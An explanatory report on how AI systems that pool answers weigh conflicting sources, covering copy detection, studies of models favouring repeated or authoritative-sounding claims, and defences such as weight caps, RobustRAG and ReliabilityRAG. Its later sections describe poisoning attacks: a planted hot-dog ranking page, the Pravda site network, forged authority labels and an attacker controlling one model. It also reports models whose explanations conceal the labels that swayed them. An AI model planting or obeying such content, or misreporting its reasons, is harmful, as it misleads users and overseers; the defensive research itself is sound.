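The statistical test can barely detect copying from an accurate source. If the sources are wrong only 1% of the time, each true value they share multiplies the odds of copying by 1.008, so a hundred shared true values only slightly more than double the odds. The copying still matters on the rare question where the original is wrong, because every copier then repeats the mistake.

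Several sources may also copy a document that is missing from the system's data. The test can still flag them because they share the document's errors, but the discount may be too large. The formula treats every pair of sources as if one had copied the other, so it discounts a source again for each copier already counted, even though the source copied only once. Suppose ten sites each took 80% of their values from the same hidden page. Together they would keep only about 1.25 votes. If nine of them had instead copied directly from the tenth and the system had detected this, each copier would keep 0.2 of a vote and the tenth site would keep a full vote, for a total of 2.8.

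Chains of copying create a similar problem. If the hotel website copied the blog and the blog copied the brochure, all three may share errors, and a pairwise test can't recover the order of copying. In simulations, Dong and colleagues added chains, loops and hidden sources, and the accuracy of the final answers didn't change with at least 50 sources. With 25 sources, it changed by at most 0.02. These results are encouraging for collections of websites, but a reviewing system with five models has much less data to compare.

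Partial copying and changes over time can also hide dependence. Berti-Equille and colleagues note that a site may copy only certain topics, or copy a page once and never update it. Its values then differ from those on the current page, and each difference counts as evidence against copying. Comparing dated versions can help, because two sites that repeatedly make the same unusual updates at about the same time are probably connected. This comparison requires facts that can change, such as the name of a bridge's operator rather than the year the bridge opened.

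Paraphrase mainly affects the citation graph. Rewording leaves a year intact, so the statistical test can still compare dates, but a program that looks for matching text may miss the connection. Longer claims are hard for both methods. In the bookstore data, each book still had four different author lists on average after the team standardised the names. Agents make this worse because they reword the information they pass along. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing, notes that reasoning, memory, tools and messages between agents can all transform evidence before it reaches an answer, and describes reliable tracing through these changes as an open problem.

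### Systems that track origins

Recent systems do parts of this work. In the Yuanbao study, researchers trained a small grader, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, to check citations in six stages, one of which tests whether they span at least two roots. It gave the right overall grade on 83.9% of test cases, up from 38.3% before training. When the researchers used its grades to train another model to write answers, the share of answers that passed the independence check rose from 31.4% to 61.7%, according to a separate judge model. The judge could have mistaken some reposts for separate evidence, so part of the gain may not be real. The grader also reads only the retrieved pages, not the documents they rely on.

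He and Yu's graph is more explicit, but it covers the memory of a single agent. Their software passed 24 hand-written test cases, but it doesn't yet follow the full graph or extract claims from ordinary text. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes SCEPTER, a system that turns claims from scientific papers into recommendations. When SCEPTER merges duplicate claims, it keeps a link to every supporting paper. These links make the claims easy to check, but they go no further back than the papers, so two papers that analysed the same patients would still look like two sources unless another step detected the overlap.

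It takes less work to tell the reviewing model to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, study this instruction with artificial yes-or-no problems in which each report is right 65% of the time and the dependence between reports is set to one of four levels. Because they know the level of dependence, they can calculate the correct probability exactly. Two matching reports should give a probability of 78% if they are independent and 65% if one is a copy, so always counting them as one gives too low a probability when the second report contains some evidence of its own. Shao and colleagues also point out that the benefit depends on how the model treats the reports without the instruction. The model can follow the instruction only if it knows which reports share a source.

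None of these systems traces origins across the answers of several models. The Yuanbao rules could in principle apply to the pooled citations of all five models, since a page's root is the same whichever model cited it. The rules still couldn't trace answers that a model gives from memory, because those answers cite no pages.

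## When the reviewing model misjudges its sources

The weights described so far are numbers that a reviewer can check. When a language model reads all the answers and documents and writes the final answer itself, there are no explicit weights. Some sources still influence the result more than others, but a reviewer can infer their implicit weights only by changing one thing in the input, such as the name on a page, and measuring how much the answer changes.

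Suppose a reviewing model reads two unlabelled pages about a bridge, one dating it to 1931 and the other to 1934, and assigns each year a probability of 50%. When somebody labels the 1931 page as coming from a government tourism office and the 1934 page as coming from a forum, the probability of 1931 rises to 70%. Its odds have risen from 1:1 to 2.33:1, so the labels had the same effect as a log-odds weight of 0.85 in favour of 1931. If earlier checks had shown that the office is right about bridge dates 70% of the time and the forum poster 85%, the weight should have been 0.89 in favour of 1934.

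### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ran this kind of test on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They made 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables by taking tables describing fictional people, buildings and organisations and changing one detail in each, such as a date of birth, to an equally plausible alternative. Because the subjects were fictional, there was no right answer for the models to have learned in training. The team also invented the sources, which were local newspapers, government agencies, ordinary people identified by name, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505.

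Each model had to choose between answers A and B. The team read the probability of each choice directly from the model, first without sources and then with them, and defined the preference for A's source as

preference = P(A with the sources named) − P(A without sources)

They averaged this over all the pairs, showing each pair in both orders because many models lean towards whichever table comes first or second.

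All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then ordinary people and social media accounts, which ranked about equally. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government sources and newspapers above both people and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

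The models applied this order without any record of how often these sources had been right, so it works like the fixed lists of source types described earlier and puts a well-placed individual at the same disadvantage. The order may still be reasonable, since a civil registry is probably a better source for a date of birth than a stranger on social media.

Asking a model which source it considers more credible is a poor substitute for measuring its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with behaviour for 15 pairs of source types in each of the 13 models, making 195 comparisons. In 139, the stated preference pointed the same way as the behaviour but was significantly stronger, and in 38 it pointed the opposite way. A reviewing system that asks its model for source weights can't assume that the model will apply them when it writes the answer.

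### The same claim twice

The team then set a government agency against social media accounts in three arrangements, and measured how much each one changed the models' original preference:

| How the social media claim appears | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different account | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both accounts | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same account | 30.0 points |

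All 13 models switched to the social media claim when given two separate tables, even when both copies came from one account. They kept favouring the government when given a single merged table. The switch is repetition bias, since the second copy from the same account added no new source or information.

A second account can add evidence if its owner found the fact independently. Suppose each account is right 70% of the time and the agency 90%. Two independent accounts have combined odds of 5.4 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for the agency, so the reviewing model should still favor the agency, but by less than it would against one account. A modest change like the one in the merged arrangement would therefore be reasonable. The much larger change with separate tables is harder to justify, because both arrangements contain the same claim from the same two accounts and differ only in layout.

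In the bridge case, the pages behind A, B and C all repeat the same brochure. If a reviewing system pastes all three pages into the model's input as separate documents, it recreates the condition in which repetition bias was strongest.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases they didn't restore the original order.

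Training worked better. The team trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to match the probabilities the original model gave when it saw each table once. The copy had to match them both when it saw each table once and when one of the tables appeared twice. The training examples used only newspapers and ordinary people as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media accounts.

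Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repeating an unsourced table from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table over the unsourced one. When the repeated table came from social media, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, but the model's preference for the government source grew from 3.4 points to 9.1. The method can therefore change the weights it is meant to preserve. The team tested it on one small model with tables of the same kind as the training examples, so nobody knows yet whether it works on ordinary web pages.

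Kawada and Kellis got a different result when they gave nine models arithmetic problems along with a tool's proposed answer, and sometimes sent the identical tool message again. Most of the models largely discounted the second copy. They also gave too little credit to a second message that differed in form but proposed the same answer. If each message alone would have added 1 to the log-odds of that answer, the two together added between about 1.3 and 1.6, whereas two independent sources should add 2.

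The difference may come from the task. The models in the arithmetic test could partly solve the problem themselves and received the messages one after another, while those in *Whose Facts Win?* could rely only on the tables. No experiment has compared the two set-ups directly. A system designer can't assume either that a model will count duplicates twice or that it will ignore them.

*Whose Facts Win?* also forced the models to choose without writing out any reasoning, whereas a reviewing system would normally let its model explain the conflict or decline to answer. When the team added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it less than 4% probability, although the tables contained too little information to answer the question. Eleven models also kept the same order of preference. That suggests the forced choice didn't create the preferences, but the team didn't test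 models that reason before answering, and all 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Impossible statistics

A source can also gain influence by sounding rigorous. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with simulated workplace chats in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party disagree about a number. The three scenarios concerned customer retention at a start-up, the return on an advertising campaign, and the prevalence of a disease. Six models (three of Anthropic's Claude models, Qwen 32B, OLMo 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4) read the chats and gave their own estimates.

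Pradhan and Goley varied how the analyst presented the estimate and measured the model's reliance on it with an index:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

An index of 0 means that the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources, and 1 means that it matched the analyst's figure. In one chat, the analyst put retention at 49%, while the others averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the analyst's margin of error looked suspiciously small, then estimated retention at 52% to 55%. The midpoint gives an index of (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.86.

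The margin of error was impossible. In another version, the analyst reports 75% retention from 2,400 accounts, with a 95% interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval from about 73.3% to 76.7%, and an interval as narrow as the analyst's would require about eight million accounts.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a plausible method greatly increased the models' reliance on the analyst, and adding valid statistics increased it further. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further increase. For example, if the description alone gave a reliance index of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.55. Technical jargon that didn't suit the task had almost no effect, so the models responded to the quality of the method, but they mostly didn't check whether the numbers were consistent with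 it.

The models could often find the flaw when they saw the analyst's claim alone. When asked to review the statistics, they criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific error. All six models named the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews. Five named the impossible correlation in the disease scenario in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. The advertising error was a p-value (a measure of how surprising a result would be if only chance were at work) too small for a test in 14 regions. No model named this error in more than 23% of reviews.

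The 74% pools all three scenarios, and they differ in an important way. The table shows the analyst's share of the total influence that the four sources had on Claude Opus 4.5, where 25% would be an equal share:

| Scenario | Named the flaw when shown alone | Method, no statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Advertising | 15% | 66% | 80% | 77% |
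| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 84% | 75% |

These shares average over chats with different amounts of agreement, so they aren't directly comparable with the 74%. In the retention scenario, adding the impossible interval to the description of the method didn't increase the analyst's influence on Opus. The same was true of Sonnet 4.5 and almost true of GPT-5.4. This is better than the pooled figure suggests, although an analyst who reports an impossible number arguably deserves less credit than one who reports none. In the advertising scenario, Opus probably couldn't recognise the error. The disease scenario is the clearest evidence for Pradhan and Goley's argument, because Opus nearly always found the flaw when it assessed the claim in isolation, but still gave the flawed claim more influence than the valid one.

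They also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical tests to apply. A real system couldn't have one, since its designer would have to know the error in advance. The index changed as follows when the analyst was alone in disagreeing:

| Model | Impossible statistics, before and after | Valid statistics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
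| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

The checklist seems to have helped the models distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones, but it also changed their overall reliance on the analyst unpredictably. The gap between their reliance on valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, though Qwen relied on the impossible ones more after reading the checklist. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced general distrust instead of discernment, because every model that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. Their conclusion describes Sonnet well, but GPT-5.4 lost very little of its reliance on valid statistics.

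The internal workings of two of the models, Qwen and OLMo, fit this account. Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal values whether the statistics were valid. A classifier trained on one scenario could usually separate valid from impossible statistics in another when the model was given only one claim, but the classifiers did no better than chance when the model was given the whole chat. The signal may still have been present in a form the classifiers couldn't detect.

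### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Kawada and Kellis found an even wider gap between how well models check answers and whether they use the wrong ones. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One task was a logic puzzle in which the model sets variables to true or false so that every condition holds. A model can check a proposed solution by going through the conditions one by one. When asked to check wrong solutions and allowed to write out their working, eleven of the models rejected at least 90% of them. When the same wrong solutions were suggested to the models while they were solving the puzzle, they adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had rejected, and Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every wrong solution, adopted them all.

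The gap was usually smaller on scientific problems, and longer reasoning narrowed it for one model, Gemma-4-31B. That model adopted 93% of the wrong answers when it had to reply briefly. When it could write out its working, it adopted 45% in the shortest third of its responses and 21% in the longest third. Most of the other models wrote very little even when they were allowed to write more.

A reviewing model also has its own opinion before it reads anyone else's answer, from memory or from an earlier step. Kawada and Kellis measured how much of that opinion survives:

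final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + effect of the new evidence

An ideal reasoner has w = 1, since new evidence doesn't erase old evidence. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a reviewing model initially gives 1934 a probability of 85%, or log-odds of 1.73. With w = 0.4, the log-odds fall to 0.69, a probability of 67%, before the model takes the new page's content into account.

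In all nine models, w was lower when the proposed answer came as a tool's output than when it came in a user's message. Within a user's message, "my calculator showed" persuaded the models more often than "I believe the answer is", by a median of about 18 percentage points. A reviewing system that delivers retrieved pages as tool output may therefore give them extra weight regardless of their content.

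The models were especially likely to accept errors they tended to make themselves. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time when somebody proposed it, but adopted comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. If a reviewing model learned 1931 from the same websites as A, B and C, it will be more likely to accept their answers than an unfamiliar error. This differs from the preference for self-written text discussed earlier because it depends on the answer, not on who wrote it.

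A source that helps a weak reviewer can harm a strong one. On problems the models almost never solved alone, showing them a nearly right answer raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems they solved 76.3% of the time alone, the same kind of answer lowered their accuracy to 22.4%. Suppose a correct suggestion raises accuracy on those easier problems to 95%. A source that is right with probability r then gives the model an accuracy of 0.95r + 0.224(1 − r), which exceeds 76.3% only if r is above 0.74. A source that is right 70% of the time would therefore lower this reviewer's accuracy, even though an ideal reasoner could learn from it.

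These were mostly artificial problems with a single correct answer or an exact test of validity, and the models were fairly small by the standards of late 2026. Kawada and Kellis acknowledge that nobody has measured how common or serious the same failures are in deployed systems.

### Familiar names

Language models learn about the reputations of real sources from their training text. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to compare pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were attributed to different outlets, and to choose the one that met higher journalistic standards. They did the same with research papers and journals, and with products and online shops. If only content mattered, the models would choose each source about half the time. Several models consistently favoured certain sources, and the larger models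 usually had stronger preferences. Different models tended to share the strong preferences, so adding a second reviewing model may not cancel the bias of the first.

Some of the models' source preferences were sensible. The models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% for papers on computer vision. Other preferences depended on how the source's name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Using one standard name for each publisher would avoid this inconsistency.

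The team also had models choose among real news articles on 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet for every event. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the team swapped the outlets' names but not the articles, the choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now carried the favoured names. Telling the models not to favour any source changed little and sometimes made the imbalance worse.

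Asking the model to favour something specific worked better. When the team asked GPT-4.1-Nano to choose an Amazon seller by price, it picked the cheapest one 70% of the time, up from 48%. This suggests that it is better to tell a reviewing model what to weigh, such as whether the page describes how its author knew the date, than to tell it to be unbiased. However, none of these choices had a correct answer, so the study can't show how often the preferences lead to errors.

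### Experts who disagree

Describing a source as an expert can change a model's verdict even when the source is unnamed. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant disagreed, without giving a reason. They either described that assistant as a specialist or gave no description. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when the other assistant was described as a specialist, compared with 10.0% when it had no description.

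Changing an answer is good if the first answer was wrong. If a model is right with probability a, changes a right answer with probability h and changes a wrong one with probability b, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × b − a × h

This is positive only if b / h is greater than a / (1 − a), so a model that is right 90% of the time must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. The threshold a / (1 − a) is the model's odds of being right, and the logarithm of those odds is its log-odds weight.

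All five models in the main test fell short of the threshold, and disagreement from a specialist lowered their accuracy by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Of four newer models that Tang and Lin tested on 250 questions, only Claude Opus 4.8 cleared the threshold. Compared with anonymous disagreement, the specialist label lowered accuracy by as much as 5.2 points, for GPT-4o-mini, and raised it by as much as 2.4 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

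Tang and Lin also gave the anonymous assistant and the specialist identical arguments, so only the description differed. The label then made three older models change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often. In the four newer models, which included GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, the pooled increase was 2.0 points, with an interval of 0.7 to 3.3. The bias appears weaker in recent models but still present.

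The effect of authority cues also varies by subject. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports that these cues changed 5.8% of decisions on average across 11 models, but 22.6% in finance and almost none in education, customer service and criminal justice.

A reviewing model can also misjudge sources when it combines documents by people with answers from other models. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models shifted towards a suggested answer much more when the prompt attributed it to human experts than when it attributed it to other language models, whether the answer was right or wrong. If D's answer were labelled as a model's output and the brochure's date as a local expert's, the labels alone could lead the reviewing model to favour 1931.

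The reviewing model's explanation is unlikely to reveal that it has misjudged its sources. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two texts, then swapped the texts' source labels and asked again. The models tended to favour texts labelled as an expert's, followed by an ordinary human's, a language model's and one of unknown origin. They mentioned the labels in at most 2% of their explanations, and usually in none. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found the same order and an 18-point shift in GPT-4o's choices when the "expert" and "unknown" labels were swapped. The later study used only 100 pairs of texts from each of two collections, and its models are now old, so the sizes of the shifts are rough. Even so, a reviewer should use label swaps, not the model's stated reasons, to infer how it weights its sources.

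### Moving the weighing out of the model

These results suggest a different division of labour, in which the language model reads and software does the weighing. Experiments support parts of this design, but none of the studies above tested the whole:

| Step | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates before the model reads them | Merging identical tables largely removed the effect of repetition | Merging paraphrased web pages works as well |
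| Check each source in a separate call | Models often named specific flaws in a claim they saw alone | Using those verdicts makes the final answer more accurate |
| Compute the weights outside the model | Weighted votes can beat majority votes on separate answers | They also beat a strong reviewing model that reads the same documents |

Schuster and colleagues kept both accounts' names on the merged table and warn against removing duplicates without regard to their sources. The system should therefore use the origins in the citation graph to decide what to merge, and treat similar wording only as a clue.

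Separate checks can raise false alarms. The six models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* criticised every valid claim, so a system that discarded each criticised source would have none left. The system should ask the reviewing model for one specific, verifiable fault, such as an interval too narrow for the sample, and have ordinary software repeat the calculation. The designer also has to measure how often the check rejects sound sources. Conflicts between pages can expose errors, but checking pages one at a time hides these conflicts, so the system also needs to compare the extracted claims, which it can do without using the publishers' names.

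Software should remove a claim that fails the check, or lower its weight, before the last model sees it. Pasting "this source failed the check" into the final prompt isn't enough, because models can reject a suggestion and still use it. Tang and Lin tried a prompt that made any change of answer depend on the evidence. It cut the number of correct answers that models abandoned from 171 to 76 when the other side gave no reasons, but helped less when the other side gave an argument.

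For the bridge, the system would extract a year and a supporting passage from each page in separate calls. It would merge the three pages that go back to the brochure, apply the measured reliabilities and calculate a probability of 88% for 1934, as before. The last model would receive that year, its probability and the newspaper passage, and would only write the sentence. A simple program could then check that the sentence still gives 1934.

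## Protecting the weights from forged sources

Computing the weights in software doesn't help if somebody has tampered with the sources. An attacker who wants a false claim to win has four main options:

| What the attacker forges | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| A single web page | Models retrieve it and repeat its claim, especially if few other pages cover the topic |
| Many sites with one owner | The system counts one source several times |
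| Signs of authority inside a text | The reviewing model gives the page more credit than its publisher has earned |
| The answers of one model in the pool | The model earns a high weight on ordinary questions, which the attacker then uses on the one that matters |

Sources are more likely to be forged on topics where someone benefits from changing the models' answers. Few people would bother to forge the opening date of a bridge, but companies have an obvious interest in what models recommend, and governments in what models report about a war.

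### The hot dog contest

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested how hard it is to plant a false claim in AI answers, as he describes in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his personal website, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", that reported an invented contest in South Dakota and ranked him first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews were repeating his ranking. Search Engine Journal reports that the article took 20 minutes to write and that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the ranking.

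Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that hardly anyone searched for the topic of Germain's page, so one page could easily dominate it. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to take his title with a page about another invented contest, but the assistant still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had mentioned his contest by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was fake. A system that counts every page mentioning a claim as support for it would count even that article.

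A rule requiring two separate origins would have kept the contest out. It would also hold back true news that only one reporter has, so it suits some questions better than others.

The test was a joke about an obscure topic, and it doesn't measure how often planted pages succeed. Companies probably often plant pages to promote themselves. Search Engine Journal cites a study of more than 26,000 web addresses that ChatGPT used as sources, in which "best X" lists made up nearly 44% of the cited page types. In some of these lists, a company ranked itself first. In the interview, Germain seems to use the same 44% as the share of cases where ChatGPT cites a company's self-ranking list, but the figure includes other lists too.

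### Networks of sites

The best-known large network is Pravda, which spreads pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains why one developer filtered such sites out of its training data. It reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed Pravda in February 2024 as a group of more than 190 sites, and that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Many of its pages may therefore come from only a few original sources.

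Researchers disagree about how often this material reaches AI answers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims, using an innocent, a leading and a malicious version of each question. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of 450 answers and debunked them in 48.22%, according to the AI Incident Database. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed that these results showed successful manipulation. In their audit of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, as UTS (2025) reports. They argue that chatbots cite such sites mainly when better sources are missing, which they call a data void. They describe their audit as preliminary and narrow.

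The choice of questions strongly affects the results. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used topics chosen for their lack of mainstream coverage, or for having very little. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. When NewsGuard tested an earlier version of Claude on the Pravda network's claims in May 2025, it gave false information in only 3 of 45 answers. The models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the questions.

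In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study that tested five models on 50 claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports that 16.6% of the answers used the organisation's material in a way that could spread its claims, 30.9% discussed the topic without identifying the source, and 52% rejected the claims. OpenAI objected that the model of its that was tested was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

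The number of articles a network publishes is a poor guide to its influence. Pravda's German site published more than 800,000 articles in three years, but chatbots cited the network in only two of 30 queries by the broadcaster NDR, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate is the product of several rough figures, including the share of Google searches about Ukraine, so the true number could be very different.

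Data voids matter for weighting because weights only compare the sources a system has found. If every page on a topic comes from one network, the system can accept that network's claim even if it gives those pages very little weight, as long as the weight is positive. The system therefore needs to decline to answer when independent support falls below a set minimum.

Blocking known sites helps only partly. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because mainstream sites carried those narratives too. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on the social media platform VK. Rewording also defeats filters that look for matching text. *A Failure-Mode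 Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) found that comparing meanings instead catches more copies but also flags more legitimate pages.

### Who supplies the label

Anyone can publish a page labelled as an official record of the transport ministry, and a reviewing model may give it extra weight because of that label. The system should therefore take a source's label from the address it fetched and its own table of ratings, and treat any label inside the page as part of the text being judged.

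*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applies this rule strictly. It assumes that an attacker can write all of a document's text and self-reported fields, so its scoring program uses none of those fields. The method relies on an outside identity provider to establish who supplied each document and to keep out fake identities. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) argues that no filter that examines only incoming documents can block the combined effect of many individually weak ones without also rejecting too many honest ones. Admitting such documents only from vetted sources avoids this limit, but open collections usually cannot verify who is submitting a document.

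Even a publisher with a verified identity, such as one backed by a signed credential, may be new. Under the uniform prior, a publisher without a record has zero weight when there are two candidate answers, so an attacker gains nothing by opening a hundred new sites. The prior based on source type is riskier. If every regional newspaper starts at 0.90, each site that passes for one gets a weight of 2.20, and three fake newspapers together get 6.59. A publisher should get that starting value only after somebody has checked that it is a regional newspaper.

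### Capping the weight of a single model

Suppose a strong model has a measured reliability of 0.98 and four others have 0.70 each. The strong model's log-odds weight is 3.89, and the other four weights total 3.39. The strong model therefore outvotes the other four even when they all agree, so an attacker who controls it can determine every answer.

This is the right outcome if nobody is interfering and the models err independently, because the odds still favour the strong model by about 1.65 to 1 when it disagrees with all the others. But a reliability measured under normal conditions may not hold under attack. *RAGStress* (2026) found that models whose accuracy differed by 44 points without retrieval came within 1.4 points of one another when given clean documents. False or contradictory documents lowered accuracy by 10 to 71 points, depending on the model. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from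 99.9% with clean documents to 50.4% with false ones.

The risk of an attack leads directly to a cap. Let π be the strong model's normal reliability and a the chance that an attacker controls its answer to this question, in which case the answer is always wrong. The model is then right with probability (1 − a)π. Even if π were 1, this couldn't exceed 1 − a, so with two candidate answers the weight should never exceed

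log((1 − a) / a)

If a is 10%, the cap is 2.20. If a is 1%, the cap is 4.60, and the strong model keeps its full weight of 3.89. The cap should therefore be lower for questions that somebody has a reason to manipulate.

The table shows how often the vote is right for two candidate answers and independent errors, if only the strong model is under attack:

| Weight of the strong model | No attack | Attacker controls it on 10% of questions | Attacker controls it on every question |
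|---|---|---|---|
| 3.89 (no cap) | 98.0% | 88.2% | 0% |
| 2.20 (capped) | 97.7% | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| 0.85 (same as the others) | 91.1% | 88.5% | 65.2% |

Once capped, the strong model is outvoted only when all four others oppose it. Without an attack, it is right and they are all wrong on 0.79% of questions, and the cap turns these into errors. On another 0.48%, it is wrong and they are all right, and the cap corrects the result. The cap therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.3 points when there is no attack, but it is worth using if an attacker controls the strong model on more than about 1.3% of questions.

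The loss of accuracy can be much larger if the weaker models aren't independent. If all four copy one page that is right 70% of the time, they will outvote the capped model whenever the page is wrong, and accuracy will fall from 98% to 70%. The system should therefore merge sources with a common origin before it applies the cap. The four would then have a combined weight of 0.85, and the strong model would outweigh them again.

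An experiment with documents shows the same trade-off. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) gave 50 search results weights that fell by a tenth with each step down the ranking, so the top result had about 10% of the total weight and the last about 0.06%. On a set of news questions, a planted document produced the attacker's answer about 22% of the time when ranked first and about 1% when ranked last. Flatter weights gave slightly more protection against a planted document at the top and slightly less against one lower down.

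### Answering from each document separately

When a model reads ten pages together, one page may determine the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each page separately and software combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a majority vote. For written answers, one version extracts keywords and counts each at most once per page. The model then writes the final answer from the frequent keywords without seeing the pages again.

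When each page counts as one vote, a planted page can add only one vote to a false answer, which makes some answers provably safe. Suppose nine honest pages give six votes for 1934 and three for 1931. One planted page can raise 1931 to only four votes, so 1934 wins whatever the page contains. In general, the leading answer is safe if its lead among the honest pages is larger than the number of planted pages.

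Xiang and colleagues tested the keyword version of RobustRAG on a set of news questions, using a 7-billion-parameter model. When one of the ten pages was planted, they could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions, whatever the planted page said. Against one real attack, in which the planted page contained instructions to the model, accuracy was 72%, compared with 5% without the defence. On clean pages, RobustRAG scored 71% and the undefended system 69%. The defence did more harm to longer texts, lowering the average quality score for biographies from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. When five of the ten pages were planted, RobustRAG could not guarantee any correct answers.

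ReliabilityRAG also has the model answer from each page separately, but a second, smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages. The main model then reads the surviving pages together, so it loses less detail than with keywords alone. Shen and colleagues compared the methods using GPT-4o-mini and ten pages, one of which contained planted instructions in the attack tests:

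| Task and method | No attack | Planted page ranked first | Planted page ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions: no defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| News questions: RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| News questions: ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Biographies (score out of 100): no defence | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies: RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies: ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

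ReliabilityRAG lost only about one point on clean data. Its formal guarantee is that the chance of excluding every planted page approaches certainty as the number of pages grows, provided that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages and the contradiction checker seldom errs. With a perfect checker, the guarantee holds as long as fewer than half of the pages are planted.

Only relevant pages count towards these limits. In the news test, an average of 26% of the retrieved pages contained the correct answer word for word, so ten pages may include only two or three useful ones. A single planted page could then make up more than a fifth of the relevant pages. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a page might look harmless when the model reads it alone but change the answer when the model reads it with others.

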